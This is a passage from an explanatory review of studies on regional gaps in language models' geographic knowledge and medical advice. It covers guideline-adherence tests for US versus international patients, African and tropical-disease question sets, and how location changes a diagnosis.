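| Pythia 2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

These figures are for the same 5,984 places. The article vectors do about as well as Pythia on R², though their typical error is twice as large. Barenholtz also looked at which words have vectors close to those of the place names. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", western ones to the names of American universities, and southern ones to words such as "dengue". Associations like these are enough to place many names very roughly on a map.

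Most of the remaining accuracy comes from getting the country right. A predictor that gives every place the average coordinates of its true country reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Llama 2 ordered places poorly within countries, with a correlation of only 0.35 between its predicted and true latitudes. When Barenholtz fitted the probes without places from one continent and then tested them on that continent, every method did worse than guessing the average location.

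Llama 2 was clearly more precise than the word vectors, and Barenholtz does not conclude that language models have no internal map. But a high probe score mostly shows that a model's activations identify the right country. Identifying the country matters for advice because laws and medical guidelines are often national, but it doesn't show that the model has learned any of them. The predicted locations are also too rough to help someone find a clinic, since an estimate 758 km from Lagos could be in Ghana.

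### Distances between cities

A worldwide R² doesn't show whether a model represents some regions worse than others. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) used four indicators to compare continents. The models tested range from BERT (2018) to GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

| Indicator | What it measures | Example of the results |
|---|---|---|
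| City names in the vocabulary | Share of cities with over 100,000 people that have their own entry in the model's word list | BERT: 60% in Oceania, 34% in North America, 5% in Africa |
| Basic knowledge | Share of capitals or large cities for which the model names the right country | BERT, large cities: 37% in Europe, 19% in Africa |
| Match between distances | How well the difference between two cities' vectors follows the distance between them (R²) | Llama 3: 0.27 in Asia, 0.18 in Europe, 0.08 in Africa |
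| Distortion index | Whether a country's cities are too far from, or too close to, other cities in the model | Llama 2: 1.07 for Europe, 1.04 for Africa, 0.86 for Oceania |

The vocabulary indicator checks whether a city's name is in a model's word list, as a substitute for counting training text that outsiders can't see. It works for BERT, whose list contains London and Paris but not Ouagadougou, but it fails for chatbots because they build most names from short fragments. The few city names in chatbots' lists tend to be ordinary words too, such as Bath.

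For the other two indicators of distance, Decoupes and colleagues calculated how different the model's vectors for two cities are. This semantic distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. They also scaled the distance on the ground to run from 0 to 1, and combined the two:

distortion index = (1 + semantic distance) / (1 + geographic distance)

If two nearby cities have a geographic distance of 0.05 and a semantic distance of 0.30, the index is 1.30/1.05, or about 1.24, so the model places them too far apart. A value below 1 means the model places two cities too close together.

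The continental averages of this index are weak evidence about coverage. Europe has a higher average than Africa in all eight models for which the researchers report it, although there is far more text about Europe. They attribute this to eastern European countries, which the models place unusually far from other cities. The formula may also contribute. Sydney is far from most large cities, so the denominator is large and the index is low, however much text there is about Australia. European cities are closer to the others on average, which raises their index.

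For each large city, Decoupes and colleagues found the five cities with the most similar vectors. In China, western Europe and North America, these were often in the same country. African cities tended to have vectors more similar to those of Western cities than to those of their neighbours. The researchers suggest that texts mention African cities alongside foreign ones more often than alongside nearby ones, but they did not test this. The pattern could matter in a disaster, when a program has to work out whether two reports from neighbouring towns describe the same flood.

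### Results that don't fit the pattern

Some of Decoupes and colleagues' own results favour Africa. GPT-3.5 named the right country for 91% of African capitals (49 of 54) but only 82% of European ones (41 of 50), though a handful of answers could account for that gap. The model also did better on large African cities (81% of 582) than on large European ones (71% of 896), and chance is unlikely to explain that difference in samples this large.

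Shared names explain some of the odd results. Many American cities are named after European ones, and a model given only "Athens" or "Rome" will usually answer Greece or Italy. This lowers the score for North America, but it is less clear why European cities did badly. The African advantage also depends on the model. Llama 3 scored about 71% on both continents, and Llama 2 did slightly worse on Africa.

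*Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) also found higher accuracy for Africa, in a test of time zones. It gave eight open models the date and time in one city and asked for the time in another, covering 289 cities in 217 countries and territories. The best model, Llama 3 70B, answered 56.1% of these questions correctly. It did best on questions involving African countries and significantly worse on those involving North America and Oceania. Accuracy showed no clear pattern by national income or population.

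The African questions may have been easier. Most African countries never change their clocks and have only one time zone, while Canada and the United States have several zones and use daylight saving time in most of them. The questions always named the country, so a model that had learned Nigeria's time zone could answer for any Nigerian city. In a sample of 200 wrong answers to a harder version of the task, about a quarter involved daylight saving. The researchers don't break these errors down by continent, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

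The test also measures reasoning as much as recall. When Holtermann and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B directly for each city's time zone, it answered correctly for 90% of them, but it often failed to use the time zone correctly in the calculation.

Accuracy was higher for cities with more familiar names. Holtermann and colleagues estimated familiarity from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text, using the sentence "I live in" followed by the city and country. Llama 3 70B answered 53.9% of the questions correctly when both names had fairly low perplexity, and 29.9% when both were in the least familiar quarter. This difference would be expected if coverage matters, but it applies to individual place names. A model could score higher on a well-known African city than on an obscure Canadian town such as Atikokan.

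Perplexity can also show how well a model predicts the way people in a place write. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) tests this with English tweets posted near 927 airports in 130 countries. The researchers built samples of about 250 tweets, using the same common keywords everywhere to limit differences in topic. They measured how well small models from two open families, OPT and BLOOM, predicted each sample.

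Dunn and colleagues found that both model families, OPT and BLOOM, predicted tweets from the United States and Britain best and those from South and Southeast Asia worst. In the largest OPT model they tested, American tweets were 1.17 standard deviations easier to predict than average. Indian tweets were 1.06 harder and Malaysian tweets 1.38 harder, but Nigerian and Kenyan tweets were only about 0.2 harder. In one BLOOM model, tweets from Argentina, Spain and Mongolia were easier to predict than Australian ones. They found no clear relationship between these scores and a country's population, its GDP per person, or the amount of air travel at each airport.

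This result doesn't necessarily contradict the strong link with GDP in TiEBe, because the two studies measured different things. Almeida and colleagues used total GDP, which is high for India because of its large population, while Dunn and colleagues used GDP per person, which is low. More importantly, a model may predict Indian tweets poorly because they contain Hindi words or local slang, even if it was trained on a lot of text about India. India ranked third in Lucy and colleagues' count of the countries that English-language websites mention, so a shortage of English text from India is probably not the main reason for its poor score. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate knowledge of language from knowledge of the world.

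Neither study directly tested whether models recall fewer facts about African countries, so neither result undermines the finding that they do. The results show that wealth doesn't reliably predict how a model will perform on a different task, and that a single ranking of countries by how well they are covered won't predict every kind of error.

### From recall to advice

Much medical advice is the same everywhere, so a model that recalls a country's statistics, events or coordinates badly can still give people there good advice. A nurse in Kinshasa who asks about a child with a fever needs to know how to test for malaria and treat it. The World Health Organization publishes malaria guidance for use in many countries, and a model could learn it from documents that never mention the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

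Law varies more from place to place, so general knowledge is less of a substitute for local knowledge. A model might still know the law of a country that rarely appears in the international news if that country publishes all its statutes free online. None of the recall tests graded answers to practical legal problems, so they can't show how often this happens.

Of these studies, the one closest to emergency work is somewhat reassuring. Decoupes and colleagues examined existing results from language models that sorted more than 77,000 tweets from 19 disasters into categories such as rescue and damage to infrastructure. The models did second and third best on earthquakes in Ecuador and Mexico, in regions they represent relatively poorly. They did worst on Hurricane Dorian and also scored low on several other American hurricanes. The type of disaster seemed to matter more than the location.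 But the tweets already contained the information needed to sort them, so a model that can recognise a call for rescue may still be unable to say where the nearest open hospital is. The tweets from Ecuador also mostly named only the country, while the American ones mentioned streets and landmarks.

Good recall doesn't guarantee good advice either. Llama 3 70B could state most time zones but still gave the wrong time. Similarly, a model might recite a country's treatment guideline when asked for it but fail to apply it when a patient from that country describes symptoms. A fair test of advice therefore has to include practical problems.

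Recall tests are most relevant when the answer is a single local fact, such as an emergency number, a clinic's address or the deadline for an appeal. A model that hasn't learned the deadline can't work it out from general legal knowledge, and a user who relies on its guess may lose the right to appeal.

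## Paired medical experiments: one patient, two countries' guidelines

Researchers can test AI medical advice directly where guidelines differ between countries. They describe the same patient twice, once in the United States and once somewhere else, and grade each answer against the guidelines in force there. A model that gives the American answer both times will be wrong for the patient outside the United States. In the largest of these experiments, which Bergamaschi and colleagues published in November 2026, seven Gemini models followed the applicable guidelines 11.1 percentage points more often for American patients than for international ones. About half of that gap remained when the researchers gave the models the right guideline.

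### Why guidelines differ

Medical guidelines can differ between countries even when doctors have access to the same clinical trials, because the committees that write them also weigh cost, available equipment and what patients will accept. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. The American guideline and the one for German-speaking countries both aim to find patients who are likely to break a bone. The American guideline combines a bone density scan with FRAX, a calculator that uses about ten facts about the patient. The German-language guideline uses a tool that considers bone density, age, gender and about 50 other variables. A borderline patient could qualify for treatment under one guideline and not the other, although neither is mistaken.

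Hospitals also organise their work around these choices. American stroke protocols usually start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug. French and Korean hospitals put more emphasis on early MRI, which reveals more about the cause and the likely outcome. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, warn that a model can disrupt this process by recommending the wrong scan. Such a recommendation can also expose the doctor to legal risk, since the standard in French malpractice law is what a reasonable clinician working in France would have done.

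### 731 patients in two versions

Bergamaschi and colleagues used 82 topics for which BMJ Best Practice, the reference work for clinicians, has both a US and an international edition. They built the test in three steps, with Gemini 3.8 Flash doing most of the work:

1. The model compared the two editions and listed differences that would change what a doctor does, such as another first-choice drug, dose limit or threshold for surgery. It ignored differences in spelling, units and drug names.
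2. In a separate check, it discarded any difference that another passage in either edition contradicted, or that would not lead to a different decision.
3. For each remaining difference, it wrote a patient whose treatment depended on it. If the editions set different risk thresholds, for example, the patient's risk would fall between them.

This produced 731 patients, about nine per topic, including the woman with diabetes whose statin depends on the country. Each patient had an American and an international version. The prompt always named the country, so the models did not have to guess it. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the answers on a four-point scale. Only the top grade, which also allows equivalent treatments, counted as adherent.

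Seven models, from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered every version five times. Their average results were as follows:

| What the model received | US cases | International cases | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 |
| The case and web search results | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 |
| The case and the matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

The levels in the top two rows are calculated from the differences that Bergamaschi and colleagues report. The matching edition raised international adherence by 18.9 points to 77.0%, so adherence started at 58.1%. Adding the 11.1-point gap gives 69.2% for the US cases. Web search raised the international figure by 4.2 points and lowered the US figure by 0.4.

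With web search, the models gave international patients a non-adherent plan 38% of the time, compared with 23% when they had the matching edition. The gap between international and American patients was almost as small with search as with the edition, so it doesn't show this difference. A developer who wants to help international patients should therefore check how often their plans are adherent, as well as how far they differ from American patients' plans on that measure.

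All seven models did worse on the international cases, so the result doesn't depend on one weak model. However, the gap applies only to questions where the two editions disagree. Nobody has measured how many of a British patient's questions involve such a disagreement, but if one in ten did, and the model did equally well for both countries on the rest, the overall gap would be about 1.1 points.

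The disputed cases also seem harder than ordinary ones, even for American patients. On a general set of 3,200 US cases, the same seven models averaged 77.4% without help, about eight points more than on the US half of the pairs. Grading may explain some of the gap, because the paired test focused on the disputed recommendation.

Most failures are probably not dangerous. In the general cases, fewer than 1% of plans contained a major deviation, such as a contraindicated drug or a missed emergency. Most of the other failures involved a missing test or a second-best treatment. Bergamaschi and colleagues give this breakdown only for the general cases, so the international ones could include more serious errors.

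"International" here mostly means wealthy countries such as Britain and Australia, so the 11.1-point gap is between the United States and places that are also well covered in training data. The gap could be larger for a country such as Malawi, but measuring that requires other tests, such as the African and tropical question sets.

### Why a gap remains when the model has the guideline

The gap fell from 11.1 points to 5.4 once the models could read the answer. It should have disappeared if missing knowledge were the only cause. By this estimate, missing knowledge accounts for roughly half of the gap.

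The gap between American and international patients narrows much less when it is measured as a ratio of failures instead of successes. Giving the models the matching edition of the guidelines cut the rate of non-adherent plans from 30.8% to 17.6% for American patients and from 41.9% to 23.0% for international ones, reductions of about 43% and 45%. International patients were 1.36 times as likely as American ones to get a non-adherent plan before the models had the edition, and 1.31 times as likely afterwards. One might expect such similar proportional reductions if the international cases were simply harder.

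The international edition may well be harder to use, because it often covers several countries' guidelines, including American ones, and the model has to work out which applies to the patient. Longer texts make this more difficult. On the general US cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 92.4% adherence with the full text on a topic and 96.2% with only the relevant extract. Using the full text lowered adherence more for the smaller Flash Lite models. Bergamaschi and colleagues did not test extracts on the paired cases, which would have shown how much of the remaining gap comes from trouble finding the right passage.

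Another possibility is that a model trained mainly on American medicine keeps applying an American threshold out of habit, even when given the British one. Models can recognise a recommendation and still fail to use it. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 recognised 71.1% to 89.6% of recommendations when these came up in a conversation, but followed only 21.8% to 63.2% when they had to advise the patient themselves. But habit can't be very strong in the Gemini models. When Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the wrong region's edition, adherence fell sharply on the American cases too, so the models often followed a foreign document over the American practice they had already learned.

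The grading could also be at fault. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same grade as a physician to 89% of 200 plans for general US cases, but nobody checked its grades on the paired cases. If it is biased towards American practice, it may have marked down some correct British plans. Bui and colleagues describe a similar problem with HealthBench, a set of health questions with written marking criteria. When researchers used it to test a chatbot for women in India, the criteria penalised dietary advice that did not match a list of fish sold in the United States and breastfeeding advice that left out American federal law.

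Trouble reading long documents seems the most likely of these explanations, because the remaining gap varies by model. The matching edition largely closed the gap for most of the five Flash models, so the two Flash Lite models, which handle long documents worse, probably account for much of the average remaining gap of 5.4 points.

### Brain scans under named guidelines

The neuroradiology study by Bazerbachi and colleagues found much larger gaps in older models. Neuroradiologists at Lille University Hospital in France looked for situations in which an American medical society and a French, British, Canadian or pan-European one gave conflicting advice about whether to scan a patient's brain or spine, which type of scan to use, or when or how to do it. They wrote 30 fictitious patient cases around these conflicts. In March and April 2025, they presented these cases to OpenAI's o3, the French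 model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

They first asked which scan to perform without naming a country or a guideline. Each of the three models gave the American answer for 27 of the 30 patients. This shows a strong American default, though not necessarily an error, since the patient could have been American. When asked in French, the models still gave the American answer for 24 to 26 patients. But French is only a weak clue to location, and some of the competing guidelines were British or Canadian.

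*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that a commercial model's emergency recommendations changed with the language of the prompt because the model inferred the patient's location from the language. The paper recommends telling the model the location explicitly.

Bazerbachi and colleagues then removed the ambiguity by telling the models which guideline to use. They repeated this with web search switched on, and with the guideline attached as a PDF. Each percentage below is based on 30 answers.

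| Model | Help given | US guidelines followed | Other guidelines followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Guideline named | 76.7% | 36.7% | 40.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | Named, with web search | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | Named, with PDF | 100.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| Mistral Large | Guideline named | 80.0% | 30.0% | 50.0 |
| Mistral Large | Named, with web search | 83.3% | 63.3% | 20.0 |
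| Mistral Large | Named, with PDF | 93.3% | 80.0% | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Guideline named | 86.7% | 30.0% | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Named, with web search | 80.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Named, with PDF | 93.3% | 86.7% | 6.7 |

Naming a European, British or Canadian guideline usually did not make the models follow it. Mistral followed it for 9 of 30 patients, compared with 24 for the American guidelines. With so few patients, Mistral's true rate for the non-American guidelines could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps of 40 points or more. With the PDF attached, the gaps were only two to four patients per model. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance, but 30 patients are too few to show that the gap has disappeared.

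Averaged over the three models, the PDF reduced the gap from 49 points to 10, a much larger proportional reduction than the matching edition produced for the Gemini models. The older models had more room to improve because they seem to have learned very little of the non-American guidelines. Their task was also simpler, since the PDF contained one society's advice and the question named that society. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because the researchers queried the models directly when the prompt only named the guideline, but used the companies' chat websites for web search and PDFs. Those websites may add their own instructions.

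Even with the document, Mistral followed only 86.7% of all the guidelines, American and other, and DeepSeek only 90.0%. Bazerbachi and colleagues suspect that the websites read some PDFs badly or that the models missed the relevant passage in a long text, which fits the Gemini models' trouble with full-length topics.

The researchers later tested MedGemma 1.5, a small Google model for medical text and images released in January 2026, and it did worse than the other three models. When they named an American guideline in English, MedGemma followed it for 15 of the 30 patients, but when they named another guideline, it did so for only one. MedGemma is far smaller than the others, so its size may matter more than its medical training.

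Bazerbachi and colleagues conclude that unbalanced training data is almost certainly the main cause. American, French and Chinese models gave similar results, which supports this conclusion because their developers probably used much of the same English text. The preferences of one company's staff would not explain the pattern as easily. But the study did not examine or change any training data, and post-training could also contribute if the people who rate answers have American practice in mind. The study also did not include Chinese guidelines, on which DeepSeek might have done better.

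Neuroradiology may also be an unusually hard test, because it has many guidelines that often contradict each other. In fields where countries agree more, a model would have fewer chances to give the wrong country's answer.

### Bowel cancer screening in four countries

*Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT-4.5 gives surgeons the right local advice on bowel cancer screening and follow-up. On 18 April 2025, researchers in Canada, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom, working from their own cities, each entered the same 54 cases. The cases varied by age and family history, and the prompts named no medical society.

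| Country | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 63.0% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| United Kingdom | 55.6% | 31.5% | 13.0% |
| Canada | 50.0% | 42.6% | 7.4% |
| Romania | 40.7% | 59.3% | 0.0% |

Italy scored higher than Canada and Britain, the opposite of what we would expect if the amount of English text decided the result. Canada came third even though Zeng and colleagues graded its answers against North American guidelines, which should have given it an advantage. Romania's last place fits the coverage explanation, but Romania was also the only country with no incorrect answers. If partly correct answers count as acceptable, Romania moves to first, with 100%, and Britain drops to last, with 87%.

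The grading probably explains much of this. Britain and Canada have detailed written guidelines. Italy and Romania lacked detailed national guidance on managing polyps and on follow-up after a test, so two surgeons from each country judged the answers by local practice. Without a rule to check against, surgeons may be reluctant to call an answer fully right or plainly wrong.

The case-by-case results show the same pattern. In the first 30 cases, Romania had the most correct answers, with 22, compared with 18 for Italy, 16 for Britain and 11 for Canada. In the last 24 cases, the Romanian surgeons graded every answer as partly correct. These identical grades reflect the grading standard, or the lack of guidelines, more than ChatGPT's knowledge of Romania.

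The language of the questions had almost no effect. When asked in Italian, the model got 64.8% of the Italian cases right, one case more than in English. In Romanian, it scored the same as in English.

Some individual errors could still matter to a patient. ChatGPT told a 65-year-old who had had a polyp removed to be screened every year, when the guidelines recommend every three years, so that patient would have unnecessary procedures. In several other cases, the heading of the answer did not match the recommendation below it. ChatGPT did correctly advise a 38-year-old with two close relatives diagnosed before the age of 50 to have colonoscopies from the age of 40, or ten years before the earliest diagnosis in the family.

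The study also shows a problem that better training data can't solve. If a country has not written a guideline, a model has no national rule to learn or retrieve, and doctors there face the same uncertainty.

### Does it matter where the question comes from?

Chatbots don't always take a user's location into account, even when they could know it. From a hospital in England, Patel and Radcliffe (2025) asked five chatbots ten common questions for *Evaluating the Readability and Quality of Bladder Cancer Information from AI Chatbots*. They noticed that only Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to recognise that they were in the UK, and it drew mainly on sources from the NHS and NICE, the body that issues England's clinical guidelines. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek relied on American sources. The two urologists found no factual errors in any of the 50 answers, but they did not check systematically whether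 the advice matched British practice.

An earlier experiment shows how easily chance can be mistaken for an effect of location. For *A comparison of large language model-generated and published perioperative neurocognitive disorder recommendations*, Saxena, Barreto Chang and colleagues (2025) sent the same English prompt to ChatGPT-4 and Gemini in June 2024 from six sites in Belgium, Canada, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. They requested a table of measures to prevent and treat confusion and memory problems after surgery. Experts scored how far each table disagreed with published recommendations, from 0 for complete agreement to 12.

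Both chatbots did worst when prompted from Turkey, with scores of 4 for ChatGPT-4 and 5 for Gemini, while the typical score was 2. The difference may be due to chance rather than region, because the researchers sent the prompt only once per chatbot from each site, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. On the American west coast, Gemini produced three clearly different tables in response to a single prompt. The experts also compared every table with the same American and European recommendations, so even a real difference would not show whether the advice suited Turkish hospitals.

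Naming a country in the prompt can also change an answer for no good medical reason. *Does Country Matter?* (2026) took the records of 156 people whom two models had correctly classified as having or not having chronic kidney disease, then added the names of different countries without changing the medical details. The answers almost never changed for people without the disease, so the changes mainly affected those who had it. Countries whose names produced similar results did not have similar rates of kidney disease or similar health systems. A model that gives different answers for Kenya and Canada may therefore be reacting to the names, without having learned anything about medicine in either country.

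### When following the local guideline is not the best care

All the paired tests treat the local guideline as the right answer, but a good doctor sometimes departs from it. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate medical AI, points out that guidelines set general professional standards, not the best treatment for an individual. An elderly patient with several diseases might do better on fewer drugs than the guidelines for each disease recommend in total. Doctors also follow guidelines less consistently than the tests might suggest. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite an audit of CT referrals in seven European countries that found adherence of 58% to 86%.

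Medical professionals disagree about whether a model should adapt its answers. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language. Anthropologists favoured adapting the answer to the culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. American medical professionals leaned slightly towards adaptation, but German and Spanish ones did not. The survey's question was about language, so the results don't show whether medical professionals want a model to follow the guidelines of the patient's country.

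A foreign guideline can also be better than none. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite early evidence from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, where support from a language model reduced diagnostic errors even when its advice did not strictly follow local guidelines. The benefit depends on whether the clinic can carry out the advice, and American guidance on treating a stroke is little use if the nearest CT scanner is a day's drive away.

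## Medical question sets from Africa, tropical disease and many languages

The paired guideline experiments mostly compared the United States with other wealthy countries. To test models on medicine in poorer regions, researchers usually collect questions from doctors or disease references there. They then compare a model's score on these questions with its score on a standard exam, typically the American medical licensing exam.

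Scores from different regions are hard to compare because the questions change too. If a model answers 88% of American questions correctly and 79% of African ones, it may know less of the medicine that African doctors need. But the African questions may also be harder, less clearly worded or wrongly marked, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which. Researchers can help separate these explanations by having human experts answer the same questions, or by changing one detail, such as the patient's location, and keeping everything else the same.

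### Exam questions from African medical schools

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors at more than 60 medical schools. The contributors came from 13 African countries, the Philippines, the United States and Australia, and about half the questions came from Nigeria. The researchers asked for African sources and ruled out American exam-preparation material. Their main comparison uses 3,910 multiple-choice questions from professors in Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Malawi and South Africa.

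The 30 models tested all date from 2024 or earlier. The table compares some of their scores with those on MedQA, the set built from American licensing exams.

| Model | US questions | African questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 79.3% | −8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 77.7% | −5.6 |
| Llama 3 405B | 80.7% | 76.3% | −4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5% | 56.3% | −1.2 |
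| Gemini Pro | 59.6% | 60.4% | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.1% | 64.5% | +2.4 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 58.6% | 66.6% | +8.0 |

The 29 models with both scores averaged only 2.1 points higher on the American questions, and eight of them did better on the African ones. The number of answer options could account for nearly all of the average difference. The American questions have four options, while about nine in ten of the African ones have five, so a guess is less likely to be right. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score 62.5% on the American questions and about 60.6% on the African ones.

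Guessing can't explain GPT-4o's drop, because a model that can answer most of the questions rarely has to guess. All seven models that scored above 75% on the American questions did worse on the African ones, by 3.5 to 8.9 points. They may lack regional knowledge, as Olatunji and colleagues suspect. But the American questions had been public for years, so these models may have been trained on some of the answers. Mistakes in the African answer key would also lower the best models' scores most, since a weak model gets many of those questions wrong anyway.

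The results by country don't follow coverage. GPT-4o answered 87% of the Kenyan questions correctly, 85% of the Malawian, 82% of the Ghanaian, 73% of the Nigerian and 70% of the South African. Malawi, which has few pages in the open training sets, came close to the American score. South Africa, which appears far more often on websites, came last, but it supplied only 54 questions, all in paediatrics, a subject on which models scored poorly.

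Most of the exam also seems to test medicine that is the same everywhere. Clinicians rated samples of the answers and noted whether each question needed African expertise. They saw at least a slight need for it in only 370 of the 1,884 ratings for GPT-4o. Its answers to those questions averaged 4.76 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.72 overall. Models also did relatively well on questions that mention an African place, though trainees wrote most of these and they may have been easier. Both results count against the idea that missing local knowledge caused GPT-4o's nine-point drop.

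A correct answer can still have little practical use. Members of the public rated GPT-4o's answers to everyday health questions an average of 4.3 out of 5 for relevance but 1.9 for reflecting the African context, and no other model scored higher on context. People still preferred the models' answers to the clinicians' answers, which were shorter.

### Are newer models closing the gap?

Models now score too high on the American exam for it to measure much more progress. Vals AI no longer tests new models for its *MedQA* leaderboard, after the best scores reached about 96.5%. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a best score of 94.7% among 14 models on the same exam. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian exam questions, the best score had risen by 10.1 points since 2023 but was still below human experts' scores. The page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *AfriMed-QA* data also lists the African set as unsaturated,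 meaning models still have room to improve.

Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*. In October 2026 they tested four fast models that assign a probability to each option without writing any text. They scored the models by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a right option above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

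| Question set | Clef | Clef-flash | GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Jev 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Medbullets (US, harder) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AfriMed-QA (mostly Africa) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MedMCQA (India) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| CMExam (China) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Three of the four models did slightly worse on the African questions than on MedQA, and the fourth did equally well on both. But all four did better on the African questions than on Medbullets, which also follows the American exams. Whether models appear to do worse on African questions therefore depends on which American set they are compared with. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, so they can't be compared with the 2024 results to measure progress.

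HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades conversations instead of exam answers. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 marking criteria from 262 physicians, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026). One of its seven themes is global health. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that this theme tests whether a model adapts its advice to places with different resources, norms and diseases. A model's score on the theme does not measure a regional gap, because the conversations are not matched with American versions of the same problems.

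HealthBench is also becoming less useful for comparing new models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index meant to reflect healthcare needs worldwide, left it out because it no longer separated them well. The index uses four of 388 candidate tests and adds one of its own, which uses cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. Another of the five covers healthcare administration in the United States, and none focuses mainly on the needs of patients and the public. The index could therefore change little even if advice to people in poorer countries improved a great deal.

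### A fever in Uganda and a fever in Norway

A patient's location can change the most likely diagnosis even when the symptoms are identical. Suppose that malaria causes 30% of fevers in a rural district of Uganda, but only one in 10,000 among Norwegians who have not travelled. Suppose also that chills with a headache are three times as common in malaria as in other fevers. These figures are invented for the example. Bayes' rule combines them:

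odds of malaria given the symptoms = odds of malaria before the symptoms × 3

In Uganda, the odds rise from 30:70 to 90:70, so the chance of malaria is about 56%. The patient needs a malaria test that day, because untreated malaria can kill within days. In Norway the chance is about 0.03%, and the first suspicion should be influenza or another common virus. For a Norwegian just back from Uganda, the chance might rise from 5% to about 14%, which also justifies an urgent test. A model needs both the patient's home country and travel history to distinguish these three cases.

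*Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such details matter. Its test, TRINDs, starts from 52 written descriptions of patients, covering 50 tropical and infectious diseases. One describes a 28-year-old man with fever, headache, a rash and confusion who sleeps during the day. He lives in Uige province, in northern Angola, and owns domestic animals. The correct diagnosis is sleeping sickness. The researchers removed or changed parts of these descriptions and asked Google's Gemini Ultra for the single most likely disease.

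| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full description | 61.5% |
| Symptoms only | 46.8% |
| Symptoms, age and gender | 44.9% |
| Full description without the disease's specific symptoms | 44.5% |

The model did best when given symptoms, location and risk factors together. The top two rows differ by about eight patients, and part of that difference comes from risk factors such as owning animals. *Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025) reports the same pattern for the newer Gemini 1.5.

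A model must also recognise the location to use it. Someone in Uige may name the province without adding that it is in Angola, and the name is of little use to a model that rarely saw it in training.

The researchers then changed the patients' location to San Francisco and left the symptoms unchanged. Accuracy fell for every combination of details that included a location, though it fell least when the model also had all the symptoms and the risk factors. Answers still counted as correct only if they named the original tropical disease, so the lower scores were partly a sign of good reasoning, because a doctor in San Francisco should also be slower to suspect sleeping sickness. Asiedu and colleagues warn that a chatbot might detect a user's current location automatically and overlook a recent trip.

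The researchers' instructions probably made the test easier than real use. They told the model it was an expert in tropical and infectious diseases, which hints at the answer, and the sample prompt includes the Uige patient and his diagnosis as a worked example. An ordinary user in Angola wouldn't give that hint, so stating the location might matter more than it did in the test.

Asiedu and colleagues contrast the 61.5% with scores of about 90% on American exam questions and conclude that models do worse on tropical disease. That comparison is weak, because the American exam is multiple choice and TRINDs requires the model to name the disease without a list of options. Seven specialists also answered the questions without looking anything up, and the researchers analysed the best five. Gemini scored significantly higher than these five did on average. It scored lower than them only on a more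 generous measure, which counted a question as correct if any of the five got it right. The low score therefore seems to be due more to hard questions than to a weak model.

### Where a model's first suspicion comes from

A model with no information about a patient's surroundings still has to treat some diseases as more likely than others. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models learn these likelihoods from real disease rates or from how often words appear together.

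Researchers searched The Pile, an open training set, for the names of 89 diseases and counted how often each appeared near words for a racial or ethnic group or a gender. They then measured the probability that models trained only on The Pile assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". This gave two rankings of the groups for each disease, one from the text and one from the model. For 15 of the diseases, official American statistics provided a third ranking.

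To compare rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of groups:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

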